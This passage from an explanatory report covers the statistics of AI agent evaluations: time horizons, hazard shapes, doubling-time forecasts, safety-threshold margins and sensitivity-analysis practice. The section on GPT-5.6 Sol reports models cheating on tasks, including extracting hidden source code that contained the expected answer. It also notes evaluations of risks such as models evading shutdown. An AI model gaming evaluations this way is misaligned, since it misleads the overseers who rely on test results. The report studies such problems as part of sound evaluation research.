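Repeated runs provide information that the success curve lacks, just as rerunning inputs shows whether rare failures are concentrated on a few of them. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), which proposes reliability measures for AI agents, uses the name pass^k for the probability that all of k runs succeed. (The k there is a number of runs, not the Weibull shape.) On a task with success probability p and independent runs, two successes have probability p². In Zhao's statistical model,

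p² = e^(−2Z × (t/s)^k) = e^(−Z × (2^(1/k) × t/s)^k).

The right-hand side is the probability that one run succeeds on a task that is 2^(1/k) times as long and has the same Z. If Z has the same distribution at every task length, averaging over tasks preserves the relationship:

chance that two runs succeed at length t = chance that one run succeeds at length 2^(1/k) × t.

The 50% horizon for two successes is therefore the ordinary 50% horizon divided by 2^(1/k). For an AI model with a 4-hour horizon, the two-run horizon is 1 h 41 min if k is 0.8, 2 hours if k is 1 and 2 h 50 min if k is 2. Under constant hazard (k = 1), two runs of a one-hour task are as likely to both succeed as one run of a two-hour task. If the hazard rises (k > 1), the risk of failure is higher in the second hour of the longer task than in the first, so the two one-hour runs are more likely to succeed.

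The comparison doesn't depend entirely on the Weibull formula. Zhao proves that if the average hazard from the start of a task never increases as the task goes on, the two-run horizon is at most half the single-run horizon. A two-run horizon clearly longer than half the single-run horizon is therefore evidence against a constant or steadily falling hazard, provided the other assumptions hold.

The same formula applies to any number of runs. If ten runs must all succeed, the 4-hour horizon shrinks to 24 minutes under constant hazard but only to 76 minutes when k is 2. Zhao cites a preprint by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría that estimated four-run horizons from METR's data. On average across AI models, single-run horizons were 2.33 times as long as four-run horizons on the original suite and 2.39 times as long on Time Horizon 1.1. Under constant hazard within tasks, they would be 4 times as long.

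### Repeated runs in METR's data

Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's repeated runs agree much more often than independent runs with the same fitted success rates would. Zhao used this agreement to estimate 1/k for each AI model on both versions of the suite, and resampled task families to get intervals. The ratio of the single-run horizon to the two-run horizon, 2^(1/k), is easier to interpret than 1/k. A ratio of 2 means the hazard is constant, and a ratio below 2 means it rises.

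For Claude Opus 4.6, the ratio of the 50% horizon to the horizon for two successes is about 1.45, with a 95% interval from 1.2 to 1.9. Zhao estimates the model's 50% horizon at 11 h 4 min, so its horizon for two successes is about 7 h 40 min. Assuming a constant hazard would give 5 h 32 min.

In none of the main analyses did any AI model's interval lie entirely above 2, so the repeated runs give no clear sign of a declining hazard. Failing to detect a decline doesn't rule one out, though. For AI models with 50% horizons of at least 100 minutes, many intervals lay entirely below 2:

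| Data used | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 AI models | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks with measured human times | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Only tasks with estimated human times | not available | 0 of 6 |

The evidence for a rising hazard on the current suite disappears when Zhao separates the tasks by how METR obtained their human times. This may be partly because smaller sets of tasks give wider intervals, but the estimates also changed. The median ratio across all eligible AI models was 1.6 with all tasks, 1.7 with only the tasks whose times were measured, and nearly 2.0 with only those whose times were estimated, although these medians cover slightly different groups of models.

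That shift could come from errors in the estimated times or from differences between the tasks themselves. Classical error divides the true 1/k by b, the fraction from the earlier calculation of how noise stretches horizons. If b is 0.64, a true ratio of 1.5 would appear as 1.9. Berkson error would leave the ratio unchanged.

The two suites also do not provide independent confirmation, since they share 155 tasks and 1,707 runs. On the original suite, the case for a rising hazard is strongest in the comparison of different batches, but Zhao did not separate measured from estimated times in that comparison.

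### Assumptions behind the repeated-run estimates

The calculation treats runs as independent once the task is fixed. If METR launches several runs together and a server fault spoils all of them, their results agree for a reason unrelated to the task. This lowers the ratio and makes the hazard appear to rise. Comparing runs from different batches removes the problem only if the batches don't share faults. For Opus 4.6, this comparison gives a ratio of about 1.5, with an interval from 1.2 to just over 2, so constant hazard remains possible.

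Zhao found no clear sign of extra correlation within batches, but the test was weak, detecting a true extra correlation of 0.1 in only 5% to 13% of simulations. For the leading AI models on Time Horizon 1.1, an extra correlation between 0.26 and 0.65, depending on the model, would by itself bring the estimate back to constant hazard. The test ruled out an average correlation that large across all the AI models on that suite, but could not rule one out for the leading models on the original suite.

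Another assumption is that the spread of the risk multiplier Z is the same for short and long tasks. This could easily be false, because METR's very short tasks are simple questions and its longest are research projects. Zhao's estimates also assume a log-logistic success curve, but Nguyen and Fithian found that the curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. When Zhao used a curve with no fixed shape instead, every interval included constant hazard, but the intervals were too wide to be informative.

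Even if all of this holds, k describes what happens within a task only if a task that takes a person t minutes behaves like the first t minutes of a longer one. METR's data can't be used to test this assumption because they contain no task at two different lengths. Without it, a k above 1 means only that the risk of failure grows faster than human time, perhaps because longer tasks are disproportionately difficult for AI models. *Beyond pass@1* gives a reason for caution about using human time here, since its pilot study found that human time and the expected number of agent steps can diverge considerably between kinds of work. It therefore records the two separately.

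Zhao's paper is a recent single-author preprint. Its central mathematical point about mixtures rests on well-established results and is easy to check, so it is a sound objection to inferring from a success curve that the hazard declines within tasks. The evidence that the hazard rises is much weaker, because it depends on the assumptions made and on the source of the human times.

### Data that would settle the question

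Many runs on easy tasks would show which curve to use for high reliability. With a 4-hour 50% horizon and the parameters in the first table, an AI model would fail on 0.3% of one-minute tasks under constant hazard, 1.0% with the log-logistic curve and 2.6% with the Weibull. A test with about 500 different one-minute tasks, each run once, would have roughly an 80% chance of distinguishing 1.0% from 2.6%. That is more than twice as many tasks as METR's whole suite contains. The tasks would also need careful checking, because one broken task in 100 would add about 1 percentage point to the failure rate.

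Rerunning each task can show how success rates vary from task to task, but it can't replace testing on different tasks here. Zhao cites a preprint by Pranay Mahendrakar that recommends publishing the distribution of these success rates.

Easy tasks would also test the assumption, shared by all three curves, that success approaches 100% as tasks get shorter. Suppose the AI model with the log-logistic curve also fails 1 task in 200 for reasons unrelated to length, as in Barry's version with a reliability ceiling. Its 99% horizon would fall from 57 seconds to about 25 seconds, and it would have no 99.9% horizon.

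To find out how the hazard changes within a task, evaluators need to observe the same task at several lengths. Zhao suggests repeatedly running nested versions, in which each shorter task is the opening part of a longer one. Suppose an AI model completes the first hour of a project in 80% of runs. It would then complete the first four hours in 41% of runs if the hazard is constant, 60% under a Weibull distribution with shape 0.6, and 3% with shape 2. With a hundred runs, the standard error of the four-hour rate would be about 5 percentage points, small enough to distinguish these predictions for that project. Evaluators could also insert a mistake early in the work and see whether the AI model recovers, which would help separate the effect of earlier errors from the difficulty of the later steps.

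## When a wrong assumption changes a trend or a safety decision

Forecasts of AI progress usually depend more on the doubling time, the time it takes the longest 50% horizon to double, than on any single time horizon. In METR's January 2026 note, Thomas Kwa wrote that the original paper's most important results were the doubling time and the date it implied for a one-month horizon, 2030. Some errors that would distort a single horizon do not affect the doubling time, while others change it greatly.

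### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

If horizons grow exponentially, an AI model released at time d has a horizon of

h(d) = h₀ × 2^(d/D),

where h₀ is the horizon at time zero and D is the doubling time. Taking logarithms to base 2 gives a straight line with slope 1/D:

log₂ h(d) = log₂ h₀ + d/D.

An error that multiplies every horizon by c raises the trend line of log₂ horizon by log₂ c but doesn't change its slope, so the doubling time, D, stays the same. The date at which the line reaches a given horizon moves earlier by D × log₂ c. For example, if the doubling time is four months and all horizons are estimated at twice their true length, every forecast date is four months too early.

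Now suppose the error grows with release date and multiplies each horizon by 2^(gd). The slope becomes 1/D + g, so the measured doubling time is

D / (1 + gD).

If the true doubling time is six months and the error doubles over two years (g = 1/24 per month), the measured doubling time is 4.8 months.

An error in the estimated horizon of the newest AI model alone has a similar effect. Suppose five models came out six months apart, with true horizons of 15, 30, 60, 120 and 240 minutes, and an analyst overestimates the last one at 360 minutes. A least-squares line through all five gives a doubling time of 5.4 months instead of 6. A line through the last three gives 4.6 months, and a line through the last two gives 3.8. One bad estimate for a recent model therefore distorts the trend most when the analyst fits only the most recent models, which is an obvious way to look for a change of pace.

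The regularization mistake described in Barry's March 2026 analysis for METR made growth in 50% horizons look too fast, because it raised the horizons of strong AI models and tended to lower those of weak ones.

Errors in human times can also change the slope of the trend if they vary with task length. Kwa argues that such errors would matter little in the long run, because the tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length, or about 13 doublings. An error that grew steadily to a factor of 2 at the long end would add one more doubling and shorten the measured doubling time by about 7%.

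The same error matters much more over a shorter period. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 came out nine months apart, and METR's January figures put their horizons at 60 and 320 minutes, which implies a doubling every 3.7 months. If people took half the recorded time on METR's long tasks, and Opus 4.5's horizon were 160 minutes, the doubling time would be 6.4 months. Kwa credits this concern to his colleague Tom Cunningham, who pointed out that METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025 because most of the longer tasks have no measured human times.

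ErnestScribbler's variations all changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but ErnestScribbler also identifies one bias that can't be tested with the public data. If more skilled people attempted the harder tasks, the recorded times for those tasks are too short relative to the easy ones, and time horizons have grown faster than METR's figures imply.

### Doubling times for different periods

In January 2026, METR published doubling times for three periods on both versions of its suite (95% intervals in parentheses, where METR gives them):

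| AI models released since | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth per year at the newer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 197 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

A horizon of one working month (167 hours) is about five doublings from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes. Reaching it would take 2.7 years at the first rate on the newer suite, 1.8 years at the second and 1.2 years at the third.

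Changing the task suite barely affected the first row, partly because METR reused its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The change shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth because GPT-4's horizons fell and those of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose. The new value is inside the old interval, but METR notes that this is weak reassurance. The interval describes the results that an entirely new set of tasks might give, but the two suites share most of their tasks.

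All these figures predate the March correction, which should lengthen the more recent doubling times somewhat. Jonas Moss's February 2026 reanalysis, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, gives an indication of how much, because its item-response model did not contain METR's mistake. With GPT-5.2 included, the doubling time was 4.3 months (3.7 to 5.1), practically the same as METR's 131 days.

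*BRIDGE* (2026) gets about 6 months, closer to METR's figure for the whole period since 2019. It uses AI models' results to estimate the difficulty of tasks from several benchmarks, then converts difficulty into human time. The conversion assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, but Nguyen and Fithian found that this assumption fails for METR's tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes.

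### Four trajectories with the same past

A doubling time is meaningful only if growth is exponential. Moss fitted four trajectories of ability over time to the Time Horizon 1.1 data. In the linear one, horizons grow exponentially. The quadratic one accelerates, the power law can speed up or slow down, and the saturating one levels off. Their scores for predicting held-out results were too close to distinguish them, and their average squared errors were nearly identical.

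Their forecasts for the 50% horizon differ widely (95% credible intervals in parentheses):

| Trajectory | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
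| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

Moss included a 125-year horizon because AI Futures, a forecasting group, associates that length with automated coding. The linear and quadratic forecasts are 10 months apart for the one-month horizon and 31 months apart for the 125-year horizon. Moss says the intervals are too narrow because the calculation treats the human times as known.

By comparison, an error in the level of a time horizon does limited harm. Moss's typical and marginal 80% horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet differ by a factor of 26, or 4.7 doublings. At 4.3 months per doubling, that difference should delay the linear forecasts by about 20 months, and Moss's dates for both thresholds do move by that much.

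METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defends the exponential trend, which fitted AI models released up to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic trend in the horizons themselves. METR also rejects a trend that levels off, because it has seen no sign of slowing and because small differences in early data can produce very different ceilings. These are good reasons to describe past growth as exponential, but they don't rule out mild acceleration. Kwa himself guessed in reply to Moss that a slightly accelerating power law would be among the best fits since 2019.

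The trend may also have a bend. In a follow-up to Moss's post, Tomas Korenblit fitted two straight lines that meet in early 2024, with the slope rising from 0.41 to 3.14. A method that weights statistical models by their predictions gave the bent trend 64% of the weight, but Korenblit calls this "a lean, not a clear win". A bend would favor the doubling times for recent periods, while a single line would favor the longer ones.

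### The distance from a threshold

Safety decisions usually compare an estimate with a threshold. Suppose a developer must add safeguards when the horizon reaches T, and the estimate h is below T. The decision not to add them yet is correct unless the estimate is too low by a factor of T/h or more, so T/h is the margin for error. Whether an estimate is good enough for the decision therefore depends on its distance from the threshold as well as its precision. Separate errors multiply, so two errors that each make the estimate too low by a factor of 1.5 use up a margin of 2.25.

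Before it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, METR had judged that modest improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to pose a danger by speeding up AI research more than tenfold or by acquiring resources and evading shutdown. In *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* (2025), METR reached the same conclusion about the model and about OpenAI's next six months of development, provided the trend did not break.

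The new AI model's 50% horizon was 2 h 42 min (1 h 15 min to 5 h 50 min). To estimate a worst case for April 2026, METR resampled its data many times, each time estimating the horizon and OpenAI's growth rate, and extended the growth to that date. It allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had a similarly capable model 60 days before release. The 97.5% quantile of the results was 13 h 25 min. METR thought most reasonable versions of the calculation would give a horizon below 20 hours, which it considered too short for either danger.

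METR did not say at what horizon the danger would begin, so 20 hours is the most its argument covers. For the AI model itself, the margin is 20 hours divided by 2 h 42 min, or 7.4. No single error in human times or in the choice of curve that the studies above found comes close to that. For the six-month projection, the margin is only 1.5, and several errors are large enough to matter:

| Change | Factor | Projection for April 2026 |
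|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 13 h 25 min |
| Leave out seven tasks that METR found to be faulty | 1.28 | about 17 hours |
| Allow for people's failed attempts (ErnestScribbler's range) | 1.28–1.47 | about 17 to 20 hours |
| Leave out the faulty tasks and count cheating as success | 1.9 | about 26 hours |
| Systematic error in human times as large as the spread between people | 2.3 | about 31 hours |

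The projections are rough because they multiply METR's worst case by the change in the central estimate. Some of the changes are also hard to defend. METR looked for faulty tasks only among failed runs, which biases the result upward, and it considered the cheating unambiguous. Other corrections, such as accounting for noise in the human times, would probably shorten the estimated horizon and increase the margin.

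A projection above 20 hours would have weakened METR's argument without showing that the danger was real. METR also relied on AI agents' tendency to do worse in messy real situations than on benchmarks. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also failed all five attempts at each of two projects that METR thought would take a programmer more than 20 hours. The conclusion about the existing AI model was therefore solid, but the conclusion about the next six months needed this additional evidence.

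The suite could hardly have measured a horizon near 20 hours. METR constructed a hypothetical agent that matches the best AI model on each task, and its horizon was only about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty tasks.

Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research left almost no margin. Luisa Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes it as the point at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely. In August 2026, it said it did not believe it had reached that point.

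METR then spent 11 weeks examining the company's data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate from Anthropic's own index of benchmarks was 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8), up from 1.7 before METR included unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read the evidence as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold.

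When an estimate is this close, small changes in assumptions can change the conclusion. METR warns that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate were 10% higher than in that comparison period, the speedup would fall from 1.9 to 1.7. The index also covers only tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the speedup. METR attributes only about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't weigh these points well because Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR found most useful.

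### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows that a scoring rule can matter far more than the choice of curve. METR detected more cheating by this OpenAI model than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, for instance, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

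| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard the runs | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, whereas the reasonable curves for Claude Opus 4.6 differed by a factor of about 1.5.

The standard rule estimates how often the AI model completes a task without cheating. It may understate ability, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model gets a passing grade by any means, which is a poor measure of its ability to do the work. Discarding the cheating runs avoids treating them as either failures or successes, but it left no data for several informative long tasks, and the remaining runs are not a random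 sample.

Cheating can also distort the trend, because it affects the results of some newer AI models more. METR found 14 cheating runs out of 385 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and counting them as successes raised the horizon from about 2 h 45 min to 3 h 48 min, a factor of 1.4. Between that evaluation and the one of GPT-5.6 Sol seven months later, the horizon doubled about every three and a half months under the standard rule, or every month or so, possibly less, if cheating counts as success. Neither rate is reliable, because METR changed its suite in between and GPT-5.6 Sol's 270-hour horizon with cheating counted as success is far beyond what the suite can measure.

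The choice of rule also affects how the earlier projection turned out. Under the standard rule, GPT-5.6 Sol was still below the worst case of 13 h 25 min two months after the projection's end date, but under the other two rules it was far above that figure.

METR considers none of the three time horizons a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. The trend is weak support because the evaluation needed to detect a model that broke it. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the scores OpenAI supplied.

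### False reassurance and false alarm

Depending on the decision, the same error can make a dangerous AI model appear safe (false reassurance) or a safe one appear dangerous (a false alarm). An overestimated time horizon may lead a developer to add unnecessary safeguards. But a company that uses the same estimate to decide which tasks an agent can do without review may give the agent work it often gets wrong.

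The relative costs determine how much doubt is acceptable. Let p be the probability that the AI model is past the danger threshold, M the cost of missing the danger, and A the cost of a false alarm. Safeguards have the lower expected cost if p × M is greater than (1 − p) × A, which means

p > A / (A + M).

If missing the danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act whenever p, the probability that the true time horizon exceeds the danger threshold, is above 10%. Suppose the threshold is 20 hours, the estimate is 10 hours, and the true horizon has a lognormal distribution whose median is the estimate. If one standard deviation is a factor of 1.5, p is about 4% and the developer can wait. If it is a factor of 2, p is about 16% and the developer should act. A developer who understates the error from its assumptions could therefore wait when it should act.

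False reassurance usually does more damage when the potential harm is severe and nobody can reverse the decision. A developer can later restrict an AI model it offers only through its own service, but it can't recall published weights. In *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, a skeptic about AI catastrophe still sympathizes with requiring airtight proof from people who claim safety but only reasonable doubt from people who dispute it.

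False alarms are a bigger problem when the safeguard is expensive and the possible harm is small or easy to repair. They can also make people less willing to act on later warnings. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that benchmark horizons already produce false alarms. Naam compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, and finds that OpenAI's 80%-success horizon on real work grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Naam uses little if any data from Anthropic, because the company has not released comparable figures. If the finding holds more widely, forecasts based on METR's chart would lead developers to prepare too early for dangers that depend on messy real-world work. The finding would be less reassuring about dangers that depend on well-defined, easily checked tasks, which are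 closer to the ones METR tests.

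## How to run and report a sensitivity analysis

An error in an assumption matters most when the estimate is close to a decision threshold. An evaluator therefore needs to know how far each assumption could move the estimate, and how far the estimate can move before the decision changes. A sensitivity analysis shows both by recomputing the result under other defensible assumptions.

### The procedure

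1. State the target quantity and the decision. "The share of customers' requests that the agent mishandles" is a target quantity, but "safety" is not. Write down the threshold, and whether the estimate itself or the upper end of its confidence interval has to stay below it.
2. List the assumptions about the mix of inputs, the dependence between results, the tail and the success curve, along with the rules for grading and for leaving out data.
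3. Choose the alternatives before seeing the results they give. Each one needs a reason from outside the evaluation, such as a pilot study, usage records or repeated timings of the same task.
4. Recompute the result with one assumption changed at a time, which shows which ones matter, and then with several changed together, because separate errors multiply.
5. Find the tipping point, the smallest departure from an assumption that would reverse the conclusion. For an error that multiplies the estimate, it is the threshold divided by the estimate. For other errors, try larger and larger departures until the conclusion changes.
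6. Report every result, including the ones that changed nothing and the calculations that failed.

People who disagree about the size of an error can still use a tipping point, because they only have to judge whether the error could be that large. But a tipping point calculated with the other assumptions held fixed overstates the margin if some of them are also wrong.

### An invented case with a 1% limit

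Suppose a company will release a customer-service agent only if it mishandles at most 1% of requests in use. The company tests the agent once on each of 1,000 requests and finds three failures, a rate of 0.3%. If the trials are independent, the two-sided 95% Wilson interval has an upper limit of 0.88%, so the agent passes.

However, the requests were written in 100 families of ten, and a pilot study suggests a correlation of about 0.22 within families. The design effect is then 1 + 9 × 0.22, or about 3. Dividing the numbers of failures and trials by 3 gives roughly 1 failure in 333 trials. The upper limit for that result is about 1.7%, so the agent no longer passes. This adjustment is approximate, and three failures are far too few to check the design effect, so the final analysis should use a statistical model of the families.

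The tipping point for the design effect comes from the Wilson formula. With an observed rate of 0.3%, the upper limit is exactly 1% when

design effect = 1,000 × (0.01 − 0.003)² / (3.84 × 0.01 × 0.99) = 1.29.

With ten requests per family, a correlation of only 0.03 is enough to produce that, so the agent passes only if requests in the same family are almost uncorrelated.

The mix of inputs could matter even more. Suppose all three failures involved spreadsheets, which appear in 5% of the test requests but 20% of real ones. Failing inputs would be four times as common in use as in the test, and the estimated failure rate would be 4 × 0.3% = 1.2%. The estimate reaches 1% at the tipping point, where failing inputs are 1% / 0.3% = 3.3 times as common in use as in the test. That would happen if spreadsheets appeared in about 17% of real requests. If the upper limit has to stay below 1%, the tipping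 point is only 1% / 0.88% = 1.14 times, even if the trials are independent.

An analyst who looks for a shared feature after seeing the failures may find one that they share only by chance. If spreadsheets had nothing to do with the failures, all three failures would involve spreadsheets about 1 time in 8,000, so the link is fairly convincing. A feature present in half of the requests would appear in all three failures by chance 1 time in 8.

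Combining the two assumptions gives these estimates, with upper limits in parentheses:

| Failing inputs in use, relative to the test | Independent trials | Design effect of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Equally common | 0.3% (0.9%) | 0.3% (1.7%) |
| Twice as common | 0.6% (1.8%) | 0.6% (3.4%) |
| Four times as common | 1.2% (3.5%) | 1.2% (6.7%) |

The upper limits in the lower rows are calculated on the assumption that the ratio is known and also applies to kinds of failure that have not yet appeared in the test. Only one of the six combinations meets the company's rule.

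The company can also use the table to decide what to do next. If the failure rate in the test stays at 0.3% and the design effect is 3, about 2,300 trials would bring the upper limit down to 1%, provided failing inputs are as common in use as in the test. If they are twice as common in use, the company would need about 14,000 trials. The extra trials would have to come from new families of ten, since more requests for the old families would raise the design effect. If failing inputs are four times as common in use, no number of trials would be enough. The company should first count the spreadsheets in real requests, which costs much less than running 14,000 trials.

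### Simulating data with a known answer

A simulation can show whether an analysis recovers a known answer. The analyst chooses a true failure rate or time horizon and simulates results with the same families, runs and timing errors as the real evaluation. The analyst then runs the whole analysis on these results, repeats both steps many times, and counts how often the interval contains the true value, which is its coverage. With 1,000 repetitions, a measured coverage of 95% has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points.

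For the company's test, the beta-binomial model gives the figures that a long simulation would approach. Suppose the agent's true failure rate is 1%. If the trials are independent, the test has about a 1% chance of producing three failures or fewer, which would put the upper limit below 1%. With a correlation of 0.22 within families of ten, this happens about 10% of the time. An analyst who ignored the families would therefore approve such an agent about ten times as often as independent trials would imply.

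The same calculation shows that the agent could never have passed the planned test. With an effective size of 333, the upper limit is 1.1% even if there are no failures. The company could have found this out before paying for the test.

Simulations are good for finding programming mistakes, biased estimates and intervals that are too narrow. A simulation with known slopes would probably have exposed METR's regularization mistake, because the fitted slopes would have been too shallow on average. In METR's March 2026 analysis, Alexander Barry named simulations as a possible next step for studying errors in human times.

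A simulation tests an analysis only under the conditions its author includes. If it generates no hostile users and no rare second kind of failure, the analysis will look sound even if it would handle them badly. If the simulation uses the same success curve as the analysis, it also can't show what happens when that curve is wrong. Generating results from one curve and fitting another shows how large the error would be, but not which curve real AI models follow.

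### Comparing predictions with results

A fitted statistical model makes predictions beyond its headline number, and the analyst can compare them with the data. In the invented case, independence implies that three failures would all fall in the same family of ten only about once in 14,000 tests. If they did, the analyst should drop the independence assumption. If they fell in three different families, the data would be consistent with independence but not strong evidence for it, because three failures are too few to show much about correlation.

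The comparison should focus on the feature that the decision depends on. To check whether runs are independent, an analyst can count the tasks on which every run ended the same way. METR's data departed clearly from independence on this count. To check a success curve, the analyst can compare predicted and observed success rates within bands of task length. Testing against results that were not used in the fit is stricter, which is why Barry left out whole task families.

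Comparisons of this kind can also cast doubt on the data. In its work on mixed models, NIST compared the estimated difficulty of the hard science questions in GPQA-Diamond with the question writers' difficulty labels. The two were only weakly related for the 22 AI models tested. People and AI models may find different questions hard, or the labels may be wrong even for people. Either explanation would matter to an analyst who planned to use the labels to measure difficulty.

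Predictive checks detect overdispersion, bends in the success curve and differences between families, as long as the data include enough cases of each. They provide no information about inputs missing from the data, and a good fit to tasks of up to 30 hours does not support a forecast for tasks of 100 hours.

These checks also can't distinguish between statistical models that fit equally well. In the earlier example with a 4-hour horizon, the Weibull and log-logistic curves gave nearly the same results for 16-hour tasks but not for the 99% horizon, so both could easily pass a check on typical tasks.

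### A grid of reasonable analyses

When several analyses are defensible, an evaluator can run all of them, which statisticians call a multiverse analysis. The evaluator lists the reasonable options for each choice, computes the result for every combination, and checks which choices change the result.

Barry's results for Claude Opus 4.6 form such a grid, with four success curves, two sets of tasks, and human times with and without the SIMEX correction for noise. The table shows the 50% horizons, with values marked "about" calculated from Barry's percentage changes.

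| Curve | All tasks | Private tasks only | All tasks, corrected | Private tasks only, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, separate slope for each AI model | 11 h 59 min | 7 h 11 min | 7 h 38 min | 5 h 20 min |
| Logistic with a reliability ceiling | about 11 h 10 min | about 7 h | 7 h 4 min | 5 h 9 min |
| Weibull | about 11 h 10 min | about 7 h 30 min | 6 h 49 min | 5 h 13 min |
| Logistic with a shared slope | about 8 h 20 min | about 5 h 45 min | 7 h 51 min | 5 h 36 min |

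The longest of the sixteen horizons is 2.3 times the shortest, and it comes from METR's standard calculation. The choice of curve affects the horizon a good deal in the first column but hardly at all in the last, where the four results are within 9% of each other. Varying only the curve, or only the tasks, would not have shown that the curve's effect depends on the tasks.

A fifth method, local linear regression, has no corrected 50% horizon because some of its fitted curves never fell to 50% with extra noise in the human times. Barry reported that this result was missing, so readers can see that the method is unstable near the edge of the task suite.

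The close agreement in the last column doesn't prove that the true horizon is a little over five hours, because all four results use the same private tasks and recorded times and treat the timing error as classical. If much of that error is Berkson error instead, the correction is too large in every row. A grid shows how much the result depends on the choices that vary within it, but it can't detect an error common to every cell. It also can't reveal unseen inputs or the shape of an unobserved tail, although it can show that analyses that fit the data equally well disagree about them, as Moss's four growth trajectories did.

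Four of the sixteen cells have horizons above eight hours, but this does not mean that the probability of a horizon above eight hours is 25%, because adding another curve similar to the Weibull would change the proportion without adding any evidence.

### What to report

Other people can repeat a sensitivity analysis, or run one that the evaluator left out, if the report contains the following:

| Item | What readers can do with it |
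|---|---|
| Target quantity and decision rule | Check that the interval matches the claim |
| Result for each question or task | Recompute the score with other weights or groupings |
| Number of runs for each item | Separate run-to-run noise from differences between items |
| Task families | Estimate the design effect |
| Weights | See whether a few items determine the result |
| Source of each human time, with the number of timed attempts | Judge how large the timing errors are, and of what kind |
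| Items and runs left out, with the reasons | Put them back and recompute |
| Interval method | See which errors the interval covers |
| Alternatives tried, including failed ones | Find the assumptions that matter |
| Range supported by the data | Recognize an extrapolation |

The supported range includes the shortest and longest tasks, the lowest failure rate the test could have detected, and the kinds of input it left out.

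An evaluator who must keep the questions secret can still publish most of this. Readers can recompute a score or a design effect from each question's identifier, family label and results, without seeing its text.

Exclusions need particular care because faulty items affect some statistics more than others. Researchers at Princeton University found grading errors in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. An agent that confidently solved a task looked overconfident if the answer key was wrong. When the researchers used only tasks they had verified, almost every agent scored better at predicting its own failures. They warn that such errors can distort measures of reliability more than measures of accuracy.

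### The NIST draft and current practice

NIST AI 800-2 is the closest US guidance to this checklist. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary. NIST published the initial public draft on January 30, 2026 and took comments until March 31, but no final version appears to have followed. The NIST center behind the draft has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. In November 2026, the center opened comments on a separate draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is the help an AI model gives people beyond what they already know.

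According to Princeton University's comment on AI 800-2, the draft covers statistical analysis and uncertainty, and separates the randomness of an AI model's answers from the variation that comes from sampling test items. It discusses sensitivity analyses and notes that an analysis may not account for factors such as prompt format. It also suggests that evaluators consider publishing item-level results alongside averages, describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice, and asks evaluators to qualify their claims. The comment recommends that the draft also ask evaluators to report how results vary between runs of the same task, how they change when instructions are reworded, and how severe the failures are.

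The draft and the checklist both cover item-level results, uncertainty and alternative analyses. The source of human task times matters mainly for time horizons, which few benchmarks report.

International guidance has moved faster. Institutes from nine countries and the European Union completed a document for outside evaluators in July 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The document, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), still links to the NIST draft. It recommends standard errors or intervals, complete logs, the exact versions of the AI model and evaluation code, and a record of the settings evaluators tried and discarded. It also recommends calculating in advance how many items a test needs, which would have exposed the flaw in the company's plan.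 It does not cover how to interpret results, so evaluators need another source for advice on tipping points.

Published results often fall short of these standards. NIST notes that some presentations of benchmark results omit error bars. Readers can sometimes calculate an error bar themselves, but they may not have enough information to get it right. FedScoop reports that the best AI models scored about 67% on DualChem, a chemistry benchmark of 600 questions. The margin of error is 3.8 points if the questions are independent and 6.5 points if the design effect is 3. A reader would need to know which questions belong to the same family to choose between these margins.

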